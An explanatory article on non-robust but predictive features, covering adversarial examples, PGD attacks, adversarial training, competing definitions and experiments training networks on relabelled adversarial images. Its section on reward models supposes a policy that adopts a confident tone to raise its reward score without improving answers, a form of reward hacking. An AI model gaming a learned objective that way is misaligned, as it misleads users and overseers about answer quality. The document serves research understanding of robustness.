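# Non-robust but predictive features, and what they imply for learned objectives

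## Adversarial examples, reward models and the question that joins them

A non-robust but predictive feature is a pattern in data that helps a machine-learning model give correct answers on ordinary inputs, but that someone can reverse with a change too small for a person to notice. The idea comes from research on image recognition, where *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used it to explain the old puzzle of why networks that classify photographs very accurately go badly wrong when someone alters the photographs imperceptibly. A similar puzzle exists for models that score how good something is, such as the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. These models also do well on ordinary data, and developers then optimize other systems against their scores.

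### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255 that record the brightness of each pixel. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, describe how training sets those parameters. People first label a large collection of pictures. For each picture the network computes a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns the gap between those probabilities and the correct label into one number, which is high when the network is badly wrong. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Gradient descent then moves every parameter $w$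 a little way in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over small batches of pictures, many thousands of times. Researchers hold back some of the labelled pictures as a test set, and the share of these that the finished network labels correctly is its test accuracy.

This procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach the right label. A feature here is any function that turns an input into a number the model can use for its prediction. It could measure how pointed the ears are, or a faint regularity in the pixels that no person has ever noticed. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more special than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

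### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by searching for a barely perceptible change that maximized the network's error.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. According to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, Google's GoogLeNet classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy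 "gibbon" with 99.3%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the input. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every number that has a positive weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and lower every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. If there are $n$ numbers and the weights have an average absolute value of $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$, the total rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and would typically move the total by something like 0.03. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and their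 experiments support this. On handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

That attack takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes several. The attacker first fixes a limit, for instance that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. PGD then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the parameters alone, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step overshoots the limit, PGD pulls the image back inside it. Then it computes a new gradient and steps again. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

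$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The function sgn keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "plane" for an image of a dog, lowers the loss for that answer instead.

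PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that attacks of this type rarely miss a nearby perturbation with much higher loss, but the test didn't cover attacks that work differently.

### Adversarial training and transfer

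The obvious defence is to put the attack into the training. In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters each training image, and the network then learns to give the altered image its correct label. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a contest:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

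Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network reached 95.2% test accuracy. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% on images altered by 20 steps of PGD. For comparison, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used PGD under the same size limit to attack an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, and 99.6% of the time the network gave the specific wrong label he had chosen.

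Training on random noise protects a classifier from attack far less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the attack, and the classifiers still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits. Adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%. The classifiers are vulnerable to changes in particular directions, and random noise almost never points along them.

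Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input built against one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in 2013 with networks trained on different parts of the data. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the second model often has a quite different design. In Nakkiran's tests, 52.1% of the attacks just described also produced the chosen wrong label in a freshly trained network, far more than chance would produce with ten classes. Any account of adversarial examples has to explain why separately trained networks fail in the same way.

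### Two pictures of the same failure

Before 2019, most researchers regarded adversarial examples as flaws caused by high-dimensional inputs or limited training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as fake elsewhere. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples arise from real patterns in the data that the networks have learned correctly.

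Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs computes the score $s + 50t$ and outputs "cat" when the score is above zero. The term $s$ measures visible shape and is about +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The term $t$ measures a faint texture, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1 without anyone noticing.

On the older view, $t$ is zero in every natural photograph, so it carries no information, and its large weight of 50 is an accident that had no effect on any training picture. An attacker who pushes $t$ down to −0.1 lowers a typical cat's score from 1 to −4, and the classifier labels it "dog". Deleting the weight would fix this without changing the score of any natural photograph.

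If Ilyas and colleagues are right, $t$ is about +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A typical cat now scores 3.5, and the texture decides the cases where the shape is unclear. The same push takes $t$ from +0.05 to −0.05 and the score from 3.5 to −1.5. The model relies on a texture that does carry information, and the attacker has reversed its sign. Deleting the weight on $t$ would still stop the attack, but the classifier would then misclassify some ordinary photographs that it used to get right.

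*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, describes the contrast as one between sensitivity and reliance. If sensitivity were the only cause of adversarial examples, better models with fewer defects might stop having them. But they will persist if reliance is even part of the cause, because training for accuracy rewards a network for using the texture. The way many small changes add up is equally consistent with both explanations, since it doesn't show whether the weights those changes act on were useful.

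Reliance on useful patterns could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern in one will tend to reverse it in the other. Transfer isn't decisive evidence, since two networks trained in the same way could also share a defect. Stronger evidence came from experiments in which networks that learned only from adversarial changes could still classify unaltered photographs.

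The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues allowed from the start that adversarial examples can have other causes, and Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit defects of a single network, and concluded that adversarial examples can arise from bugs as well as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) continues the debate with a rival explanation, based on how networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

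### Reward models and policies

Unlike a photograph of a cat, a chatbot's answer to a question about grief or tax law has no correct label, and nobody can write down a formula for how good it is. Developers therefore ask people to read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score.

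The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is about 1.70, and gradient descent pushes the two scores towards each other. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change neither. Test accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred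 response has the higher score. Guessing would get half of them right.

Developers then optimize a language model, called the policy, for the reward model's scores. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats. Usually the developers also penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as. A simpler method leaves the policy unchanged, draws several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods select whatever the reward model scores highly.

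A value classifier is closely related to a reward model, but it makes a yes-or-no prediction about whether an outcome or response is good, such as whether a proof is correct or a board position leads to a win. It may be used only for prediction. Once someone optimizes for its output, it becomes a learned objective like a reward model, meaning a score learned from data and then used as the target of optimization.

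Test accuracy measures how well these models do in distribution, on inputs from the same source as the training data. For a reward model, that source is a set of prompts, the language models that wrote the responses, and the people who compared those responses. A policy optimized against the reward model is a new source. Optimization favors responses that score well, and these may be unlike any in the training comparisons.

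Suppose the better answers in those comparisons also tended to sound more confident, because writers who knew their subject wrote with more assurance. A reward model could learn to add 1.5 points for a confident tone. This would raise its test accuracy, since tone does help identify the better answer in that data. But a policy can adopt the tone without improving its answers. The reward model would then give a confident answer an 82% chance of beating an equally good answer in a plainer tone.

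A reward model that had learned to recognize knowledge and one that had learned to recognize tone might have the same accuracy on the test set. If part of a learned score's accuracy comes from cues that can change while quality stays the same, what can we infer from high test accuracy about how the score will behave once an optimizer starts to maximize it?

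## What makes a feature predictive but easy to push

A confident tone in an answer and a faint texture in a photograph can both help a model on ordinary data, and both are easy to change. For problems with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, Ilyas and colleagues define one measure of how well a feature predicts the label and another of how well it still predicts the label under attack.

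### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues first shift and rescale every feature $f$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. The usefulness of the feature is its average product with the label:

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right]$$

When the two classes are equally common, this is the correlation between the feature and the label. It is 1 for a feature that always equals the label and 0 for one unrelated to it. If the value is negative, flipping the feature's sign makes the feature useful.

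For robust usefulness, an attacker sees each input and its label and picks the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and inf stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero and non-robust if it falls below zero, which means the attacker has reversed the correlation. A feature can be robust against a weak attacker and non-robust against a stronger one, so the label "non-robust" only makes sense with a stated limit on the permitted changes.

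Ordinary training takes no account of the second number. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, for a classifier that adds up features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[y\left(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\right)\right] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \rho(f)$$

This simple loss depends on the features only through their usefulness. If two features both have a usefulness of 0.3, gradient descent raises their weights at the same rate, even if an attacker could reverse one and barely change the other. With the losses that developers use in practice, a feature's weight also depends on how much it overlaps with other features. But these losses are also computed only on unaltered training inputs, so they include no penalty for how much an attacker could change a feature by slightly altering the input.

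Adversarial training adds that penalty by computing the loss after the attack. It discourages fragile combinations of features, not just individual fragile features, because the attacker has to choose a single change to the whole input, and a change that lowers one feature may raise another.

### Nine hundred weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even though small changes to its inputs can reverse almost all of its predictions. For example, the classifier might use 900 cues, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. A single cue is nearly useless on its own, because its sign matches the label only 54% of the time.

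Averaging all 900 cancels most of the independent noise, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033, while the mean stays at 0.1 times the label. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise goes against the label by more than three standard deviations, so it classifies 99.87% of cases correctly.

If an attacker can change each cue by up to 0.2, a fifth of the noise in that cue, they can shift every cue by 0.2 against the label. Each cue's mean then goes from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label. The noise still cancels in the average, but the shift doesn't because it is the same in every cue. The average is now right only when the noise favours the label by more than three standard deviations, in 0.13% of cases. The same shift defeats any classifier that relies on these cues, which Tsipras and colleagues see as a possible hint about why attacks transfer between models.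 Someone who wanted a high average could shift every cue upwards in the same way.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that checks the result. It applies to linear features, which multiply the input numbers by weights $a$ and add them up. If $s$ is the standard deviation of that sum over the data, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit, then

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

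The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is its sensitivity, or how far the attacker can push it. The value of $\|a\|_*$ depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If each cue has its own limit, as here, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The average gives each cue a weight of 1/900, so the weights sum to 1. Its variance over both classes is 0.01 from the difference between the classes plus 1/900 from the noise, so its standard deviation $s$ is about 0.1054. The usefulness is 0.1/0.1054, or 0.949, and the sensitivity term is 0.2/0.1054, or 1.897. Subtracting the sensitivity term from the usefulness gives −0.949.

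The full model of Tsipras and colleagues also has one strong cue, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.2 can't change the sign of a cue that is always +1 or −1. The formula gives these values:

| Feature | Usefulness | Sensitivity term at $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| One weak cue | 0.100 | 0.199 | −0.100 |
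| Average of 900 weak cues | 0.949 | 1.897 | −0.949 |

Averaging makes the weak cues about nine and a half times as useful and as sensitive. Adding more cues would raise accuracy further but make the average no harder to reverse. An attacker can reverse it only if their limit exceeds 0.1, half the gap between the two class means. With a limit of 0.05, the average would keep a robust usefulness of 0.474 and still classify about 93% of attacked cases correctly.

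A classifier could ignore the weak cues and use the strong one, but then it would be right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any more accurate classifier must be vulnerable to attack. Consider inputs where the strong cue is +1 and the weak cues point to −1. In natural data, these arise mainly when the label is −1 and the strong cue is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases with that label. Under attack, they also arise when the label is +1 and the strong cue is right, which happens in 95% of cases with that label. The two groups look alike, so a classifier that gets the natural ones right must get the attacked ones wrong, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common. A classifier that is right on 99% of natural inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, however much data it is trained on.

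They also prove that the training method determines which solution a linear classifier learns. If the weak cues are slightly stronger, with means of at least 0.133 for 900 cues, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on natural inputs and less than 1% on attacked ones. Adversarial training gives 95% on both.

This trade-off depends on the strong cue being imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds one that is accurate and fragile. So when training produces a fragile classifier, a robust one wouldn't necessarily have been less accurate.

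### Two distances

Ilyas and colleagues generalize the example with a model of two Gaussian classes. Each class is a cloud of points, and the clouds' centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. Both clouds have the same shape, which may be narrow in some directions and wide in others.

A classifier that has learned the centres and the shape measures distance relative to the spread of the data, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. A change of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, and as 0.2 where it is 5. But the attacker's limit applies to the ordinary straight-line length of the change, regardless of direction, so the attacker gets the most effect by moving the input in the directions where the data varies least.

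To put a number on this mismatch, Ilyas and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty of weight $C$ on larger changes. If the data have variance $v_i$ in direction $i$, and there are $d$ directions, the attack raises the loss of the ordinarily trained model, up to a constant factor, by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

With $C = 2$ and two directions, the sum is 1.56 if both variances are 2, but 3.44 if they are 3 and 1, even though the total variance is the same. For a given total variance, the sum is lowest when the variance is equal in every direction, which is also when the two distances agree up to scale.

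The 900 cues show the same kind of mismatch with a different limit. Their noise is equal in all directions, so distance in the data is straight-line distance. Shifting every cue by 0.2 moves an input a distance of $0.2 \times \sqrt{900} = 6$, which is the distance between the two class centres. But the attacker's measure is the largest change to any single cue, which is only 0.2.

Adversarial training in the Gaussian model leaves the learned centres unchanged and makes the learned shape rounder. The classifier then relies less on narrow directions, including ones that would have helped it on natural data.

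The loss in the formula measures how improbable the inputs are under the learned model, not how often the classifier picks the wrong label. The class centres don't appear in the formula, so a narrow direction along which the two classes coincide adds as much as one that separates them, even though only the direction that separates them is a useful feature.

Results on Gaussian data also may not carry over to image networks. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, trained a linear classifier on 100 numbers per input while an attacker shifted each number by up to four times its class mean. Although the attacked training data looked entirely mislabelled, the classifier reached perfect accuracy on unattacked test data. With the simplest loss and an attack larger than the class mean, each update moves a negative weight up by a large step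 and a positive weight down by a smaller one, so the weights spend most of training on the correct side of zero. But when Hayes trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 under an attack of about half the full pixel range, its accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

Hayes stresses that this doesn't contradict the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It does show that a result can hold for Gaussian data and fail for images. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, note a mismatch in the other direction. On some Gaussian problems, ordinary training is enough to make a linear classifier robust, whereas real networks trained that way are fragile. Tsipras and colleagues, however, did find the predicted pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, and adversarial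 training didn't. The Gaussian models prove that a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse, but it takes experiments to find out whether photographs contain such features.

### What the definition lets in

Goh searched for useful, non-robust features among simple linear features of CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which images of trucks and frogs vary, and found none. The fine-grained, high-frequency features were fragile but also less useful. He could, however, build features that met the definition in two ways. One was to pool many fragile and nearly useless features, as in the example of the 900 cues. He considered this closest to what the definition was meant to capture. The other was contamination, or mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

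We can contaminate the strong cue by adding a second number that is independent of the label and has a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplied by ten so that both parts have a variance of 1. After rescaling, the sum has a usefulness of $0.9/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.64. The attacker can shift the strong cue by 0.2 and the meaningless part by 2, so the sensitivity term is $2.2/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.56, and the robust usefulness is −0.92. By the definition, this is a useful, non-robust feature. But all of its information comes from the strong cue, which is robust on its own, and nearly all of its sensitivity comes from the meaningless number. Deleting that number would make the feature more useful and more robust, as one would expect of a bug.

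Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on all natural inputs but differs on inputs right next to them. The two are equally useful, since usefulness depends only on natural inputs, but an attacker can reverse the second by slightly changing a natural input. Every distribution therefore has non-robust features, so finding them in a particular distribution is not a discovery.

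If the texture $t$ in the cat-and-dog score $s + 50t$ is zero in every natural photograph, as the older view holds, the score equals $s on all of them and is useful. But an attacker who shifts $t$ by 0.1 moves the score by 5, so the score is also non-robust. The definition of a useful, non-robust feature therefore includes the kind of defect that Ilyas and colleagues wanted to contrast with real patterns in the data.

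Nakkiran asks instead for a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on which functions a classifier might compute. He says he knows of no satisfactory one.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues concede that their framework allows contaminated features, and say that developing a more precise one is important future work. But they argue that their experiments rule out contamination as an explanation. They trained networks on images that had been attacked towards a wrong class and labelled with that class, and the networks still classified ordinary images correctly far more often than chance. If the features had been contaminated, the attack would have changed only the meaningless part. The networks would then have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong label, and would have failed on ordinary images.

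Their reply to Nakkiran addresses his experiments but doesn't directly address the charge of vacuity. Elsewhere in the discussion, they accept that only certain network designs may be able to learn the features that cause adversarial examples. This concedes much of his point, since whether such a feature matters then depends on the classifier as well as the data. Their reply to Goh is a fair defence of the claim about real networks, but it rests entirely on the experiments, because the definition alone isn't enough to distinguish a pattern in the data from a defect in a model.

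### Later definitions

Most later definitions narrow which functions count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in the last layer before a network's final decision. This excludes functions that the network never computes, including the odd ones Nakkiran had in mind. But a unit could be contaminated and still count as a useful, non-robust feature.

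*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) derives features from the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, this kernel measures how much a parameter change that alters the network's output on one also alters its output on the other. In the limit of infinitely wide networks trained in tiny steps, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. Its eigenvectors then split the network's prediction into a specific set of functions, which are the features.

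This is probably the best of the later definitions for practical use, because nobody can add an arbitrary mixture to the list. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that the features were similar across network designs, and that the robust ones tended to have the largest eigenvalues, which means networks learn them first. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves a version of that link between eigenvalues and robustness. According to the review *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the useful but non-robust functions look like random patterns to a person. The list still depends on the network design, though, and a practical network's kernel can change a lot during training.

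Tsilivis and Kempe also replace correlation with accuracy, and call a feature non-robust only if an attack drives its accuracy to zero or close to it. This changes how some borderline features are classified. If the attacker could shift the 900 cues by 0.12, their average would still be correct about 27% of the time, but its robust usefulness would be −0.19. It would therefore be non-robust by the 2019 definition but robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's.

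Li and Li avoid the problem by specifying how the data arise. In their model, an image consists of patches. A few patches carry a strong signal of the class, like the ears of a cat, and many carry a weak signal that looks like noise. By construction, the strong signals are the robust features and the weak signals are the non-robust ones. Li and Li prove that a two-layer network with ordinary training mainly learns the weak signals if there are enough of them. For instance, if each signal contributes the cube of its strength, one patch of strength 5 contributes 125, while 1,000 patches of strength 1 contribute 1,000 in total. Adversarial training suppresses the weak signals and strengthens the learning of the strong ones.

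The completely clear difference between real patterns and defects is an assumption of this model. Nobody has a list of the true signals in photographs. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds artificial data on the same plan and describes its version as "necessarily an approximation".

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses an alternative definition, under which a feature is non-robust if an attack can make its whole distribution nearly the same in both classes. A test based on averages can classify the same feature differently. Suppose a cue is always 0 for dogs and either −3 or +3.2 for cats, equally often. A shift of 0.2 reverses the order of the two averages, but checking whether the cue is near zero still separates the classes.

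*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) scores a feature separately on the loss of the best predictor built on it and on how far an attack can move it. The two scores describe a feature more fully, but a contaminated feature would still score as predictive and easy to move. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) allows usefulness and robustness to be defined over different distributions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) keeps the 2019 definitions but examines whether the features stay useful under other kinds of training.

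Nakkiran wanted a way to identify the features from the geometry of the data alone, which none of these definitions provides. The original definition is still in use, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) refers readers to the 2019 paper for the formal version. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off in its own models entirely to non-robust features, but still treats how to identify the useful ones as the key question.

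## Experiments that train networks on non-robust features alone

To find out whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets that keep some kinds of feature and scramble others. They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so the researchers used previously trained networks to separate the kinds of feature. An adversarially trained network relies mostly on robust features, while an ordinary network relies on any feature that predicts the label.

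### Rebuilding images from a network's features

Just before its final decision, a network computes a list of numbers, and the decision is a weighted sum of them. Ilyas and colleagues treat these numbers as the features that the network uses. To build the robust set, they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and took each training image $x$ in turn. They then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the network computed nearly the same list for it as for $x$:

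$$\min_{x_r} \left\| g(x_r) - g(x) \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the list of numbers for an image, and $x_r$ is the rebuilt image, which takes the label of $x$.

Suppose $x$ is a cat and the randomly chosen starting image is a truck. Other cats will start from frogs, ships or birds, so whatever remains of the truck does not help predict the label "cat". In the finished set, only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should predict the label. This assumes that gradient descent does not change any of the other features.

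The non-robust set comes from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. Images in the robust set visibly resemble the class on their label, while those in the non-robust set still look mostly like the starting image. A person therefore can't see why our truck is now labeled "cat".

Ordinary training on the robust set should produce a robust network if fragility comes from non-robust features in the data, but a network as fragile as before if it comes from ordinary training itself. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with attacks that limit the straight-line length of the change to an image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each by about 0.009, or 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale.

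| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. This supports the hypothesis, although the network remained much less robust than the adversarially trained one. New networks of a different design gave the same results, so the rebuilt images didn't just encode the parameters of the network used to make them.

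The labels in the non-robust set look wrong to a person, yet a network trained on it classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly. But the procedure doesn't keep the changes to the images small, so some visible content may have been transferred along with the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built two more sets with a strict limit on the size of the change.

### Relabelled adversarial examples

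For the random-label set, they drew a class at random for each training image and used PGD to change the image, by a length of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the set looks like normal photographs with nonsensical labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". Because the classes were drawn at random, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label.

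The fixed-shift set uses the same attack but labels each image as the next class on the list. In CIFAR-10, every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". A person could learn this rule from the set and would then mislabel every ordinary photograph.

The two views make different predictions for the cat-and-dog score $s + 50t$, where $s$ measures shape and $t$ a faint texture. In a random-label set, shape is useless, but the attack has made the texture agree with the label, so a new network would learn to use texture alone. If ordinary cats have a texture of about +0.05, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, the new network gives them a score of about 2.5 and classifies them correctly. If the texture is zero in every natural photograph, as on the older view, the network can only guess.

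Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on the original test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-shift set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

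Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks also reached 55% (random-label) and 44% (fixed-shift) on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the widely used original.

The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes. If those classes are about equally large, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. But training on either set would not favor that answer, because the random labels are spread evenly over the nine classes and the fixed-shift set gives all the dogs another label.

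### Why the fixed-shift set is the stricter test

In the random-label set, an attack towards "ship" might add a faint trace of something a person would recognize as ship-like. Because the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the label, a network could learn from these traces and gain some accuracy from robust features. A control experiment suggests that this can happen. Ilyas and colleagues built another random-label set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which small changes to non-robust features can't easily fool. A network trained on that set reached 25.2% accuracy on the original test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

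In the fixed-shift set, visible content predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong label on the test set. Suppose there are two classes, and every cat photograph has a texture of −0.05 and the label "dog", while every dog photograph has a texture of +0.05 and the label "cat". Shape $s$ and texture $t$ both predict these labels, so a network might learn the score $-s + 50t$, where a positive score means "cat". An ordinary cat, with a shape of +1 and a texture of +0.05, then scores −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is correct. If the network gave texture a weight of only 10, the same cat would score −0.5 and be classified as a dog. If the texture were zero in natural photographs, the network would misclassify all of them.

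The 43.7% accuracy is therefore more impressive than it looks, because a network that learned only from shape would score close to zero. The control experiment confirms this. When Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-shift set by attacking an adversarially trained network, a network trained on that set scored only 5.8% on the original test. It had learned the shift from visible content, and gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images.

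The network trained on the main fixed-shift set gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images and the other eight wrong labels for 40.1%, or about 5% each. The higher rate for the shifted label shows that the network had learned something from visible shape too. But it gave the correct label, which the non-robust features indicated, for the remaining 43.7% of images, nearly three times as often as the shifted label.

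Engstrom and colleagues rest their reply to Goh on this result, which contaminated features could not have produced.

### Transfer between network designs

If two networks fail on the same altered images because they use the same non-robust features, a design that learns those features easily should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They built a fixed-shift set by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained each design on it. Separately, they trained each design on ordinary images and measured how often attacks built against the ResNet-50 also fooled these networks.

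The attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from the fixed-shift set. The pattern held when Ilyas and colleagues, at Nakkiran's suggestion, counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific wrong label the attacker wanted.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the evidence is a correlation across five designs. A design might do well on both measures for some other reason, such as processing images much as the ResNet-50 does.

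### Replications

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the random-label set reached 62.0% accuracy, close to the 63.3% from 2019, but those trained on the fixed-shift set reached 33.4%, down from 43.7%. The training recipe may partly explain the drop. Ilyas and colleagues trained on the fixed-shift set without randomly cropping or flipping the images, whereas the standard recipe of Crawford and colleagues includes crops, flips, small rotations and changes of colour. Even so, 33.4% is far higher than a network could reach by relying on visible content, which this set pairs with the wrong class.

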